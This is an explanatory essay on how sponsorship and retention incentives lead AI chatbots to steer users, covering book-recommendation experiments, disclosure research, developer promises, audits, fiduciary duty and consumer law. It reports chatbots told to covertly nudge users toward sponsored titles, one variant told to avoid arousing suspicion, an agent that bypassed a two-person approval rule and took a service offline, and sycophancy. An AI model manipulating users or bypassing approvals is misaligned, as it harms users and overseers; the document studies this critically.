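The researchers secretly chose one title in five at random to be "sponsored", so people unaffected by the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

The study had five groups of about 400 people. One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. Another used a chatbot that displayed five books at a time, the sponsored one first, with the catalogue's own descriptions. For the other three groups, the chatbot wrote the descriptions itself, and its system prompt included an instruction to "strongly nudge the user" towards sponsored books. Of these three, one got no warning, one got a warning and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, and one had a chatbot with extra instructions to avoid arousing suspicion.

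| | Chose a sponsored book | Said they noticed bias | Kept the book instead of taking $1 | Kept it after learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33% | 32% |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30% | 27% |
| Persuasive chat | 61.2% | 22.3% | 38% | 32% |
| Persuasive chat with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 39% | 34% |
| Subtly persuasive chat | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38% | 33% |

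Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself. 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book from the search page and 26.8% from the neutral chatbot, a gap that could be due to chance. Persuasion more than doubled the chatbot's figure. Out of 100 people, about 27 would have chosen a sponsored book without persuasion. If persuasion put none of them off, it changed the choice of about 34 of the other 73, or nearly half.

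### Why wording mattered more than order

Listing a book first helps it mainly when people don't read further, and five short descriptions take little time to read. The neutral chatbot also gave people no reason to prefer the first book. On average, the persuasive chatbot wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and it was far more likely to use superlatives and to link the book to the reader's tastes. It rarely made claims that contradicted the catalogue.

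The chatbot also made the unsponsored books less attractive, by adding caveats or by describing them in a flat sentence that gave no reason to read them. These two tactics had the strongest links with people's choices. When a chatbot expressed reservations about every unsponsored book and no sponsored one, people were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book than when it treated them alike. The corresponding figures were 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 for appeals to personal taste. These are only associations, because the models varied their tactics with the conversation. Superlatives were so common that the researchers could not isolate their effect.

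People may have missed the steering partly because it relied on these tactics. Readers know that praise can be advertising, but a dull sentence about a rival book does not look like an advertisement.

Salvi and colleagues used five models, and the share of people who chose a sponsored book from the persuasive chatbot ranged from 48% with GPT-5.2 to 68% with Claude 4.5 Opus. With only about 80 people per model, these differences were not statistically significant. Claude's result is still surprising, because it almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably in Wu and colleagues' flight tests. Wu and colleagues only asked the model to give sponsors priority, whereas Salvi and colleagues told it to persuade and added that participants had consented to deception. Restraint under a mild instruction may therefore be weak evidence of how a model will respond to a strong one.

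### How many people noticed

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The researchers gave each person a score equal to the percentage of their named books that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias. The average score was 17.9% with the persuasive chatbot and 9.5% with the subtle one.

Most people scored zero because they noticed no bias. Those who noticed bias in the persuasive chatbot usually identified it correctly, since 80% of the books they named were sponsored. On the search page, only 24% of the named books were sponsored, which is close to guessing.

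About 11% of people reported bias even when the system only changed the order of the books. Blatant persuasion raised that figure by about 12 percentage points and subtle persuasion by about 4, though the second increase could be due to chance. In the earlier $20 subscription example, steering was profitable if the chance of discovery was below about 4%. Blatant persuasion would therefore lose that developer money, while subtle persuasion might roughly break even. The chance of discovery is probably lower in ordinary use, because nobody asks users afterwards if they noticed bias.

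However, the chatbot steered users less effectively when it was subtle. To avoid suspicion, it appealed to personal taste less often and described the other books more fully, and the share of sponsored choices fell by 20 percentage points.

### What the labels changed

With the warning and labels, 55.5% of people still chose a sponsored book, 5.7 points fewer than without them. The difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a 15.2-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the labels may have had a moderate effect that the experiment was too small to confirm. Even a 15.2-point reduction would leave about 46% choosing sponsored books, far more than with the neutral chatbot. The comparison is slightly weaker than one within a single randomised experiment, because the researchers tested the labels in February 2026 and the unlabelled chatbot in January.

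Only 40% of the people shown labels said they had noticed bias. Some may have overlooked the labels, but others may have seen them and not considered an openly promoted book a sign of bias. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people noticed which books were sponsored without connecting this with the chatbot's arguments. The label identified the sponsored book but did not indicate that the chatbot had also played down the other four.

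### A book or a dollar

To find out how much people valued their choice, the researchers offered them $1 in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and the groups did not differ significantly. The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment and which books had sponsors, and let people choose again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion groups, by 3 points with the neutral chatbot, and by 1 point with search, which was not a significant change. In the unlabelled persuasion group, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book now took the money, while 5 people switched from the money to the book.

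The decline was just as large among people who had seen labels all along. They apparently learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels, though an explanation about manipulation may itself have put people off.

Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot created real conviction, since people it had persuaded kept their books as often as anyone else. This is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that people who were steered lost little by it and so had little reason to give the book up. The catalogue came from lists of the decade's best books, and the researchers chose the sponsored titles at random, so a sponsored book was probably about as good as the others.

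The dollar offer also shows that the stakes were low. More than 60% of participants preferred $1 to a book that typically cost several times as much, so many of them can't have cared much which title they got. The sponsored books also cost them nothing extra. It would probably be harder for a chatbot to sell a flight that costs $750 more than another. But a real sponsor could promote its product only to people likely to want it, which might make persuasion more effective than it was with random books.

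Participants rated their experience with the persuasive chatbot the same as with the neutral one, at 4.16 out of 5, compared with 3.85 for search. A developer that judged its shopping assistant by user satisfaction would see no difference between an honest version and one that steered users.

### People who notice and follow anyway

In an earlier experiment, many more people noticed the steering. Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, 2024) had 528 people in Britain talk to a GPT-4 shopping assistant for up to ten minutes about two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*. The assistant had instructions to favour one novel without lying. Participants then said which novel they would buy, although no sale took place.

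Reversing the instructions would have changed the choice of about 36% of participants. The study had no neutral assistant, so this figure compares steering towards one book with steering towards the other. If both were equally effective, each moved about 18% of participants away from the book they would have chosen with a neutral assistant. That is roughly half the effect of the persuasive chatbot in the later study, which used newer models and blunter instructions.

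About 61% correctly said the assistant had tried to influence them, and nearly all of those knew which book it had favoured. Werner and colleagues had told participants in advance that the assistant worked for a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, and they paid a bonus for correct answers about the steering. Having only two books to discuss also made the assistant's preference easier to see. People who noticed it still chose the favoured book significantly more often. The effect seemed somewhat larger among those who did not notice, but the evidence for that difference was weak.

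Noticing the steering may fail to protect people because it doesn't give them a better answer. A reader who realises that the assistant is pushing *Norwegian Wood* still has to rely mostly on the assistant's own descriptions to choose a book. She may also think, correctly, that a biased adviser can be right.

### Ads that look like sources

In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied ads that a chatbot wove into ordinary help, such as meal plans and cover letters. They divided 179 Americans into six groups of about 30. Each group used either GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5, with no ads, hidden ads or labelled ads. The label was a small "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of an answer.

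People who used GPT-4o with hidden ads rated its answers as more credible and helpful than people who used it without ads. Some mistook links to advertised products for references, which fits Li and Aral's finding that links raise trust whether or not they are valid. Others noticed brands such as Coursera but assumed that the chatbot named them because they were popular. Ads in GPT-3.5's answers did not raise its ratings. The groups of 30 people were too small to measure the effect precisely.

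Ads can also spoil the text a chatbot writes for a user. One participant, apparently a teacher, asked for a cover letter, and the chatbot wrote one that described her making classroom materials with Canva, a design program it was advertising.

About half of the people in the labelled groups did not notice the link, and only four clicked on it. About 18 asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to stop. One asked whether it was being paid to advertise, and complained that the chatbot had said no. An assistant that answered such questions truthfully might inform more people than a link in the corner.

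With GPT-4o, people rated labelled ads lower than hidden ones on every quality Tang and colleagues measured, so the labels affected what people thought of the chatbot even though many missed them. The study did not measure purchases, and the book experiment suggests that a lower opinion of the adviser may change few choices. When the researchers later asked directly about advertising in chatbots, many participants called it manipulative or intrusive, including some who had just been satisfied with the answers.

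### Why disclosure can make advice worse

Researchers had found disclosure less helpful than they hoped long before chatbots. In Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), people guessed the value of a jar of coins and earned more for closer guesses. They got advice from someone who could be paid more if they guessed too high. Advisers who had to disclose this conflict of interest exaggerated more, and their listeners did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

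The researchers give two reasons for the extra exaggeration. The first is strategic, because advisers who expect listeners to discount their advice will exaggerate more to compensate, as in the earlier hotel example. The second is that disclosure leaves advisers feeling "morally licensed", as if the warning had met their obligation to the listener. iMediaEthics' *Do Disclosures of Conflicts of Interest Make Matters Worse?* quotes Don Moore's explanation that people who have just behaved honestly feel entitled to be a little bad.

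Suppose an adviser with an undisclosed interest recommends a hotel that is $50 a night too expensive, and the traveller books it. If disclosure leads the adviser to recommend a hotel *e* dollars more expensive still, and the traveller to book one *d* dollars cheaper than recommended, she overpays by 50 + *e* − *d*. Disclosure helps her only if *d* is larger than *e*. If *e* is $40 and *d* is $25, she overpays by $65 a night, $15 more than without disclosure.

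A language model presumably feels no moral debt, and in the book experiment the labels hardly changed what it wrote, except that it sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. In the formula's terms, *e* was close to zero, and the labels failed because readers discounted the recommendations too little. But the company that writes the model's instructions may react as human advisers do. The labelled chatbot sold sponsored books to 55.5% of people and the subtle one to 40.7%, because a chatbot that hides its purpose has to persuade less forcefully. If adding a label lets a company persuade as hard as it likes, disclosure could lead to more steering than secrecy does.

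Listeners may discount advice too little because they don't know how much a conflict of interest has affected it. In *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, Moore gives the example of a doctor with an outside business relationship. Someone might conclude that the relationship probably influences the doctor, but not know by how much. A "Sponsored" label also doesn't show how much the sponsor influenced an answer.

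*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) later identified one remedy. People discounted biased advice better when they saw it beside unbiased advice. An assistant could show its sponsored suggestion next to the one it would make without a sponsor. In Maier and colleagues' tests, the customer's request for a comparison table worked in a similar way. In the book experiment, readers could see other books beside the sponsored one, but the same biased chatbot had described them all.

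### What disclosure is still good for

None of these researchers wants conflicts of interest to stay secret. Daylian Cain has said so, according to iMediaEthics, but he added that transparency almost always works less well than people expect. Even in the book experiment, labels raised the average detection score from 17.9% to 35.1%. The people who noticed could have avoided the assistant next time, but a single session would not show whether they did.

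Labels also help researchers and investigators. Emma Lurie and her colleagues could count ChatGPT's ads and work out who received them because the ads were clearly marked. Without labels, an outsider who sees a brand in an answer can't tell whether the brand's maker paid for the mention or the model learned the name from its training data. Tang and colleagues also raise this difficulty. A duty to label makes enforcement simpler too, because an investigator would need to prove only that a company took money and left off the label, not that the answer was bad for a particular user.

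Disclosure can also discourage companies from taking the money at all. A developer that has to declare its sponsors may prefer to have none.

Evidence from medicine is mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) describes research on American laws that make public what drug companies pay doctors. In Massachusetts, such a law reduced prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. But prescriptions of generic drugs fell as well as those of branded drugs, so the law did more than steer doctors away from expensive brands, and fewer prescriptions do not necessarily mean better treatment. A federal law had little effect on average payments and led companies to pay more to fewer doctors. Moore concludes that the conflicts of interest are the real problem, and that people should try harder to eliminate them instead of merely disclosing them.

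### What people say about ads

In a survey that Ipsos (2026) published in February, 63% of 1,085 American adults agreed that ads in AI search results would make them trust the results less, and 25% disagreed. Only 36% agreed that ads would simplify their shopping, so some people's tendency to agree with whatever a pollster reads out can't explain much of the 63%.

These opinions seem to conflict with the experiments, where most people took the sponsored book despite a warning, but someone can trust an assistant less and still follow it, particularly when choosing between free books. The survey question also brings to mind ads that people can recognise, which they may well resist. Search Engine Journal reports that some early advertisers in ChatGPT saw click-through rates of about 0.91%, compared with an average of 6.4% for Google Search, although these figures come from informal feedback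 and not a controlled comparison. ChatGPT's ads are labelled and sit below the answer, whereas the promotion in the experiments was part of the advice.

According to a pollster's article in Fortune (2026), 8% of consumers would pay a monthly fee for AI without ads, while 40% would choose a free version with them. The pollster also argues that clear labels preserve trust and that hidden ads will provoke a backlash. The first claim is doubtful if it means that labels do a company no harm, because Tang and colleagues' participants gave labelled answers lower ratings. The second is more plausible, but a backlash requires someone to find the hidden ads.

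Distrust may also take longer than one session to affect what people do. Salvi and colleagues note that repeated use could make people either more trusting or more suspicious. Someone who gives up on a sponsored novel the chatbot recommended may be warier of its next suggestion, but a reader who enjoys the book may trust the chatbot more.

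## Which checks, promises and duties could make deference safer

A traveller who sees a "Sponsored" label still has to correct for a bias whose size she doesn't know. Other safeguards apply to the developer that creates the bias. The developer can promise not to steer her, or charge in a way that gives it less reason to. Outsiders can test whether it steers her, and the law can require it to put her interests first.

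### What developers promise

OpenAI published five advertising principles in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), about three weeks before the first ads appeared in ChatGPT. The most important promise for the traveller is "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." OpenAI also promises never to sell users' data to advertisers and always to offer a way to use ChatGPT without ads. It also says, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

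OpenAI makes a broader promise in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit and "not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". Under its "red-line principles", it also promises never to deliberately use system messages in its own products to make ChatGPT less objective. OpenAI reorganised the Spec in October 2026, but the blogger Zvi compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red lines unchanged.

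Under the October version, ChatGPT should not slant answers to fit what it knows about a user unless the user requests it. In an example from Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, people who have called themselves committed Democrats and later ask about a Supreme Court ruling should get both sides' arguments.

Anthropic's pledge to keep Claude free of ads also rules out product placements that the user didn't ask for. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model to consider "the long-term flourishing of the user", as Storyboard18's *Anthropic updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ with sharper focus on ethics and safety* reports. The constitution lets Claude weigh legal, financial and reputational harm to Anthropic, but otherwise tells it to give the company's interests no special weight when advising people.

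Outsiders can check some of these promises much better than others:

| Promise | What an outsider could find out |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's ads are labelled and separate from answers | Whether this is true, by looking at many conversations |
| Ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers | Whether a company's products appear more often once it starts advertising, but not why |
| ChatGPT doesn't slant answers to fit the user | Whether accounts with different histories get different answers |
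| OpenAI doesn't optimise for revenue or time spent | Very little without seeing training targets and internal memos |
| OpenAI doesn't sell users' data to advertisers | Very little without seeing contracts and data systems |
| Claude has no ads or unrequested placements | Whether ads appear, but not whether anyone paid for a mention |
| Claude gives Anthropic's interests no special weight | Whether it helps as readily with a critical article about Anthropic as with one about a rival |

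Promises about a developer's aims are the hardest to check, and their wording gives the developer leeway. For instance, OpenAI could pursue its goal of 5% more daily users without optimising for time spent, because people can return every day for two minutes. The word "non-beneficial" also lets OpenAI judge which hours with ChatGPT do people good. Because OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, a slanted answer could be a training fault instead of a broken promise.

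Some of the promises cover only OpenAI's own products. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) encourages operators to follow the same principles but doesn't require them to. An operator's instructions outrank the user's, and an operator can explicitly override defaults such as objectivity, within OpenAI's usage policies and its ban on manipulation. OpenAI trusts that businesses that restrict their users too much will lose out to competitors. Competition may limit such restrictions, because users notice them, but a traveller on a booking site is unlikely to notice an instruction to favour partner airlines.

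None of these documents prevents the company from changing its policies. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024. In January 2026 OpenAI announced ads, after internal documents had projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of the year. The promise of an ad-free option doesn't fix its price, and the $8-a-month Go plan is not ad-free.

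OpenAI at least records changes to its Model Spec in a public log, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports, so outsiders can see when the company removes a promise. A commenter on Zvi's *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0* passed on an OpenAI researcher's assurance that the published Spec was complete. A reply urged someone to press the company to confirm this in writing, which would make it harder to go back on. The October 2025 version of the Spec still warned that the public text might not include every detail.

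### Testing an assistant's loyalty

To find out whether a payment changed a recommendation, an auditor has to know what the assistant would have recommended without it. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* defines commercial influence as the difference between the two. Let π be an intervention such as an instruction to favour a hotel chain, and *x* the chain's hotel. The influence on a user *u* in a situation *c* is

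P(*x* | do(π), *u*, *c*) − P(*x* | do(∅), *u*, *c*),

where "do" means that someone deliberately sets the condition and ∅ stands for no intervention. If the assistant recommends the hotel in 30% of conversations with the instruction and in 20% without it, the influence is 10 percentage points.

An auditor who wanted an 80% chance of detecting that difference would need about 290 conversations of each kind. Detecting a difference of two points, from 20% to 22%, would take about 6,500 of each. Emma Lurie and her colleagues ran more than 127,000 conversations with ChatGPT, so outside researchers can run tests this large. But they lack a version of the assistant without the intervention. Accounts without ads may use a different model, and the developer may update the assistant between a test before an advertising campaign and one after it. A developer could solve this by giving auditors a copy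 of the whole assistant with every commercial feature turned off.

Even then, the auditors would measure influence, not loyalty. An assistant that recommends a famous chain because its training text is full of praise for the chain will do so with or without a payment, so the measured influence will be zero. An audit of loyalty therefore also needs a standard for what was best for the user. For flights, the standard could be the cheapest flight that meets all her conditions, and the auditors could report how much more the recommended flights cost. For a charming hotel, the auditors would have to ask independent judges, who may disagree.

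Some forms of influence are also harder to detect than others. *Generative AI Advertising* arranges them in four tiers. An assistant can name a sponsor's hotel, describe hotels in general more favourably than rented flats, send the traveller to a particular booking page, or gradually give her a taste for luxury. Researchers have built software that reliably finds sponsored text inserted into an answer, but it doesn't help detect a slanted description that never mentions the sponsor. Researchers would have to follow people for months to measure a change in taste.

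The remedy for a skewed recommendation depends on its cause. A payment from a hotel chain calls for disclosure, a developer's preference for its own booking service is a matter for competition law, and a hotel that plants text on its website to manipulate the assistant's output creates a security problem. All three can produce the same recommendation, so to distinguish them auditors would need to see payment records, the system prompt and the data the assistant's tools returned.

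Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, proposes reviewers who would have no commercial relationship with the developer, would see its training data, monitoring systems and cost models, and could publish what they found. They would mainly check whether developers look hard enough for harm to users, but an audit of loyalty would need the same independence.

Many audits test only the model, which is cheaper and easier to repeat than testing the whole product. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, a sentence in a booking site's system prompt made models recommend expensive flights. A test of the model alone would miss that sentence, along with whatever the product's memory, tools and page layout add. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) similarly found that in 695 reported incidents with AI agents, what people could see, stop or undo depended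 on how a company had deployed the agent as well as on the model. For example, Amazon's Kiro agent took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours after it had inherited an engineer's access rights and bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes. A test of the model without those rights would not have exposed the danger.

Wang and colleagues studied failures in general, not disloyalty specifically, and they relied on publicly reported incidents. Discreet steering would rarely be among these, because people can only report what they notice. Auditors therefore have to look for steering actively. They should test unannounced and from ordinary accounts, since a company that recognises a test can behave well until it is over, as Volkswagen did with software that detected emissions tests. They also need to repeat the tests regularly, because an operator can rewrite a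 system prompt the day after a good result.

### Should developers owe users loyalty?

Patients and clients can't check most of what their doctors and lawyers tell them, so the law doesn't rely on their vigilance alone. A lawyer may not represent both sides in a lawsuit. American investment advisers must serve their clients' best interests and either eliminate conflicts of interest or disclose them fully. American doctors commit a crime if they take payment for referring patients covered by federal health programmes. Lawyers and investment advisers are fiduciaries, who exercise judgement on someone else's behalf and must put that person's interests first. Courts often, though not everywhere, treat doctors as fiduciaries too.

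Lange argues that developers should owe users a similar duty. Developers control an assistant's training, memory and behaviour, and users can't inspect these choices, which affect their time, judgement and mental health. People also come to depend on an assistant as they use it for longer and tell it more. The developer must also have undertaken to act for the user, because control and dependence alone don't make someone a fiduciary. An employer, for example, controls employees who depend on it but isn't their fiduciary. Lange thinks developers make this undertaking by designing assistants that seem attentive and concerned and invite people to rely on them. He adds that fiduciary law typically holds people to such an undertaking even if their contract disclaims it.

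This step is the most disputable, because a hotel receptionist can also be attentive and concerned without becoming the guest's fiduciary. In response, Lange looks at what the assistant is for, how much it invites people to disclose and how long they are meant to use it. A tool for one quick question would probably not qualify as a fiduciary, but a general assistant that someone has used for months and told many personal details would. OpenAI's written promise that answers depend on "what's most helpful to you" may be better evidence of an undertaking than a friendly tone.

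Lange derives four duties from this relationship, illustrated here with possible breaches:

| Duty | What the developer would have to do | Possible breach |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Not put its commercial interests above the user's | It releases the version that brings most people back, despite warnings that it flatters them |
| Care | Look for harms that users can't detect themselves, and act on them | It never checks whether long conversations make delusions worse |
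| Candour | Tell users what they need to know, including about later changes | It secretly changes how the assistant ranks hotels |
| Good faith | Change the assistant only for purposes that fit what users signed up for | It makes the assistant argue more because it thinks this is good for people |

A duty of loyalty would help most against steering, because a fiduciary can breach it without harming anyone. A trustee who invests the trust's money in a business she profits from breaches this duty even if the investment does well. The traveller would therefore only have to show that the developer had let its own interest shape the recommendation, not that a better hotel existed, which she can seldom prove.

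Lange distinguishes between the measures a developer might try to improve. Trying to improve evidence that users benefited creates no conflict of interest. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect substitute for that evidence, so relying on them is at first a question of competence. It becomes disloyal if the developer knows the ratings are misleading and does nothing because a correction would reduce engagement. Measures tied to retention or revenue create a conflict of interest from the start. On this account, OpenAI acted under a conflict of interest in April 2025, when it gave more weight to good usage figures than to its testers' warnings about flattery.

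A fiduciary must eliminate a conflict of interest if possible. If not, she must keep it from affecting her judgement, and if that also fails, she must stop the conflicted activity. Developers could separate the teams responsible for retention from those that train the assistant, and keep records of their decisions for outside review. Lange doubts this is enough. A financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice, whereas training can build the pursuit of engagement into an assistant. But a developer could eliminate much of this conflict by keeping retention figures out of training and out of the choice between versions. It would then lose a useful, if ambiguous, sign that people find the assistant helpful.

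#### Objections to a fiduciary duty

A lawyer with a conflict of interest can turn away a client, but an assistant with a billion users may be advising both spouses in a divorce, or recommending the last cheap room in Lisbon to a hundred travellers. Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work. A workable duty would probably forbid a developer to favour itself or its sponsors, without requiring the assistant to put each user's interests ahead of every other user's.

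The duties can also conflict. To detect harms that build up over months, a developer has to watch its users more closely, which threatens their privacy. Lange accepts that a developer may know less about harms if it really chose its design to protect privacy, but not if it used privacy as an excuse for ignorance. Care can conflict with good faith too. When OpenAI made ChatGPT less flattering, it protected some vulnerable people and upset others who liked it as it was. Lange would allow changes made for legal compliance or to prevent abuse. A change based on the developer's view of what is good for users would need a stronger justification and, where possible, a setting that lets users decide. Letting users decide is reasonable for tone, but a setting that restores flattery may appeal most to the people it harms.

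In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to an earlier proposal to make online platforms fiduciaries for their users' data, because directors already owe duties to the company and its shareholders that could conflict with a duty to users. This conflict is a serious problem if the duty to users is only moral, because shareholders can sue and users can't. It is less serious if the duty is legal, since directors may not break the law to raise profits. OpenAI's main business and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against other interests, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance.

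Khan and Pozen also feared that the fiduciary label would discourage stronger regulation and be hard to enforce at scale. In reply, Lange limits his proposal to extended use of assistants and to how developers organise themselves, and presents it as an addition to regulation. This makes the proposal more practical but also weaker. A doctor's duty has force partly because patients can sue and a medical board can take away the doctor's licence. Lange's version gives users principled grounds for complaint, but nobody is obliged to act on their complaints unless legislators or courts adopt it.

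If several companies control an assistant, Lange would make each responsible for the part it controls. The developer would answer for how it trained the model, and a booking site would answer for the instructions it added. A traveller using the site would still have to find out which company had steered her.

### What existing law covers

American law already forbids much of what the traveller has to fear from sponsors. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. Under the commission's long-standing test, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to her decision. Leaving out a fact can be deceptive too. A paid hotel recommendation that looks impartial fits this description, much like the rankings the commission acted against in 2020.

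The same Act gives published promises some force. If payments influenced ChatGPT's answers while OpenAI told people they didn't, the commission could treat the promise as deceptive. OpenAI could still openly withdraw the promise, but a company has less freedom to change its rules for data people have already given it. In 2004 the commission acted against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course, for applying a looser privacy policy to data it had collected under a stricter one.

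But consumers can't sue under the Act, although many state laws let them sue. Investigators still have to suspect something before they demand documents. Retention is also harder to fit into the test than sponsorship, because there is no payment to disclose. The lawsuits that eight states filed against OpenAI in October 2026 may show how far consumer law applies to an assistant's agreeable design.

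The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights also mentions California's SB-942 as a possible model. That law requires disclosures about AI-generated content, so the traveller would learn that a machine made something but not who paid for it. The Center proposes going further, with regular independent audits, strict separation between the ad and alignment teams, and a ban on paid influence over answers. A ban would be easier to enforce than a rule against harmful influence, since investigators would only need to show that a payment affected the answer. It would not cover a developer that promotes its own products without payment.

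European consumer law addresses hidden payments more specifically. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids traders to present paid promotion as editorial content. Since 2022, it has also required them to disclose clearly when someone has paid for a higher ranking in the results of a consumer's online search. The law defines ranking as the prominence given to products by whatever technical means, which is probably broad enough to cover a chatbot's list of hotels. But these rules only require disclosure, and people followed the chatbot's sponsored suggestions almost as often when they saw labels.

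The EU's AI Act goes beyond disclosure by banning AI systems that use deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques to distort people's decisions, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. An assistant that pushed payday loans on someone who can't pay her rent might meet that condition. One that cost each of a million travellers an extra $50 a night probably would not, even though together they would lose at least $50 million.

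### Subscriptions and advertising compared

A user who pays for an assistant gives its developer a reason to please her instead of an advertiser. But paid plans can still include ads, as ChatGPT's Go plan does, and a developer can still receive payments from sellers when a plan has no ads. By May 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity had built ways to buy products through their assistants. A developer that earned a fee on these sales would have an interest in what its subscribers bought. Perplexity says advertisers can't pay to appear among its related products.

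Subscriptions also change what a developer gains from heavy use. A company that sells ads can earn more from every extra conversation. With a flat fee, each extra conversation uses computing power and brings in no revenue, so the company has no direct reason to prolong conversations. But it needs people to renew. Suppose 95% of subscribers renew a $20 plan each month. The average subscriber then stays for 20 months and pays $400. If the renewal rate rises to 96%, the average subscriber stays for 25 months and pays $500. That extra percentage point is worth $100 per subscriber, whereas in August 2026 ads brought OpenAI only about $1 a year per weekly user. Better answers could raise the renewal rate, but so could flattery or a growing attachment to the assistant.

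Sycophancy can arise under any revenue model, as Lange points out. An ad-free assistant can recommend hotels impartially and still tell a user that she was right to shout at her sister. A company that depends on retaining users has less reason to correct such sycophancy.

Developers that sell subscriptions also have an interest in upselling. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether she needs the more expensive plan is asking the seller, but she can at least see that interest and check the plan's limits herself. A developer that charges by the amount of text or work has an interest in long answers and unnecessary steps, like a lawyer who bills by the hour.

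The biggest weakness of subscriptions is that most people don't have one, and OpenAI defends its ads as a way to pay for wider access. If only ad-free plans came with loyalty to the user, that loyalty would go mainly to people who can afford $20 a month. A cheaper protection for everyone else would be to keep ads outside the answers and let independent auditors check that they stay there.
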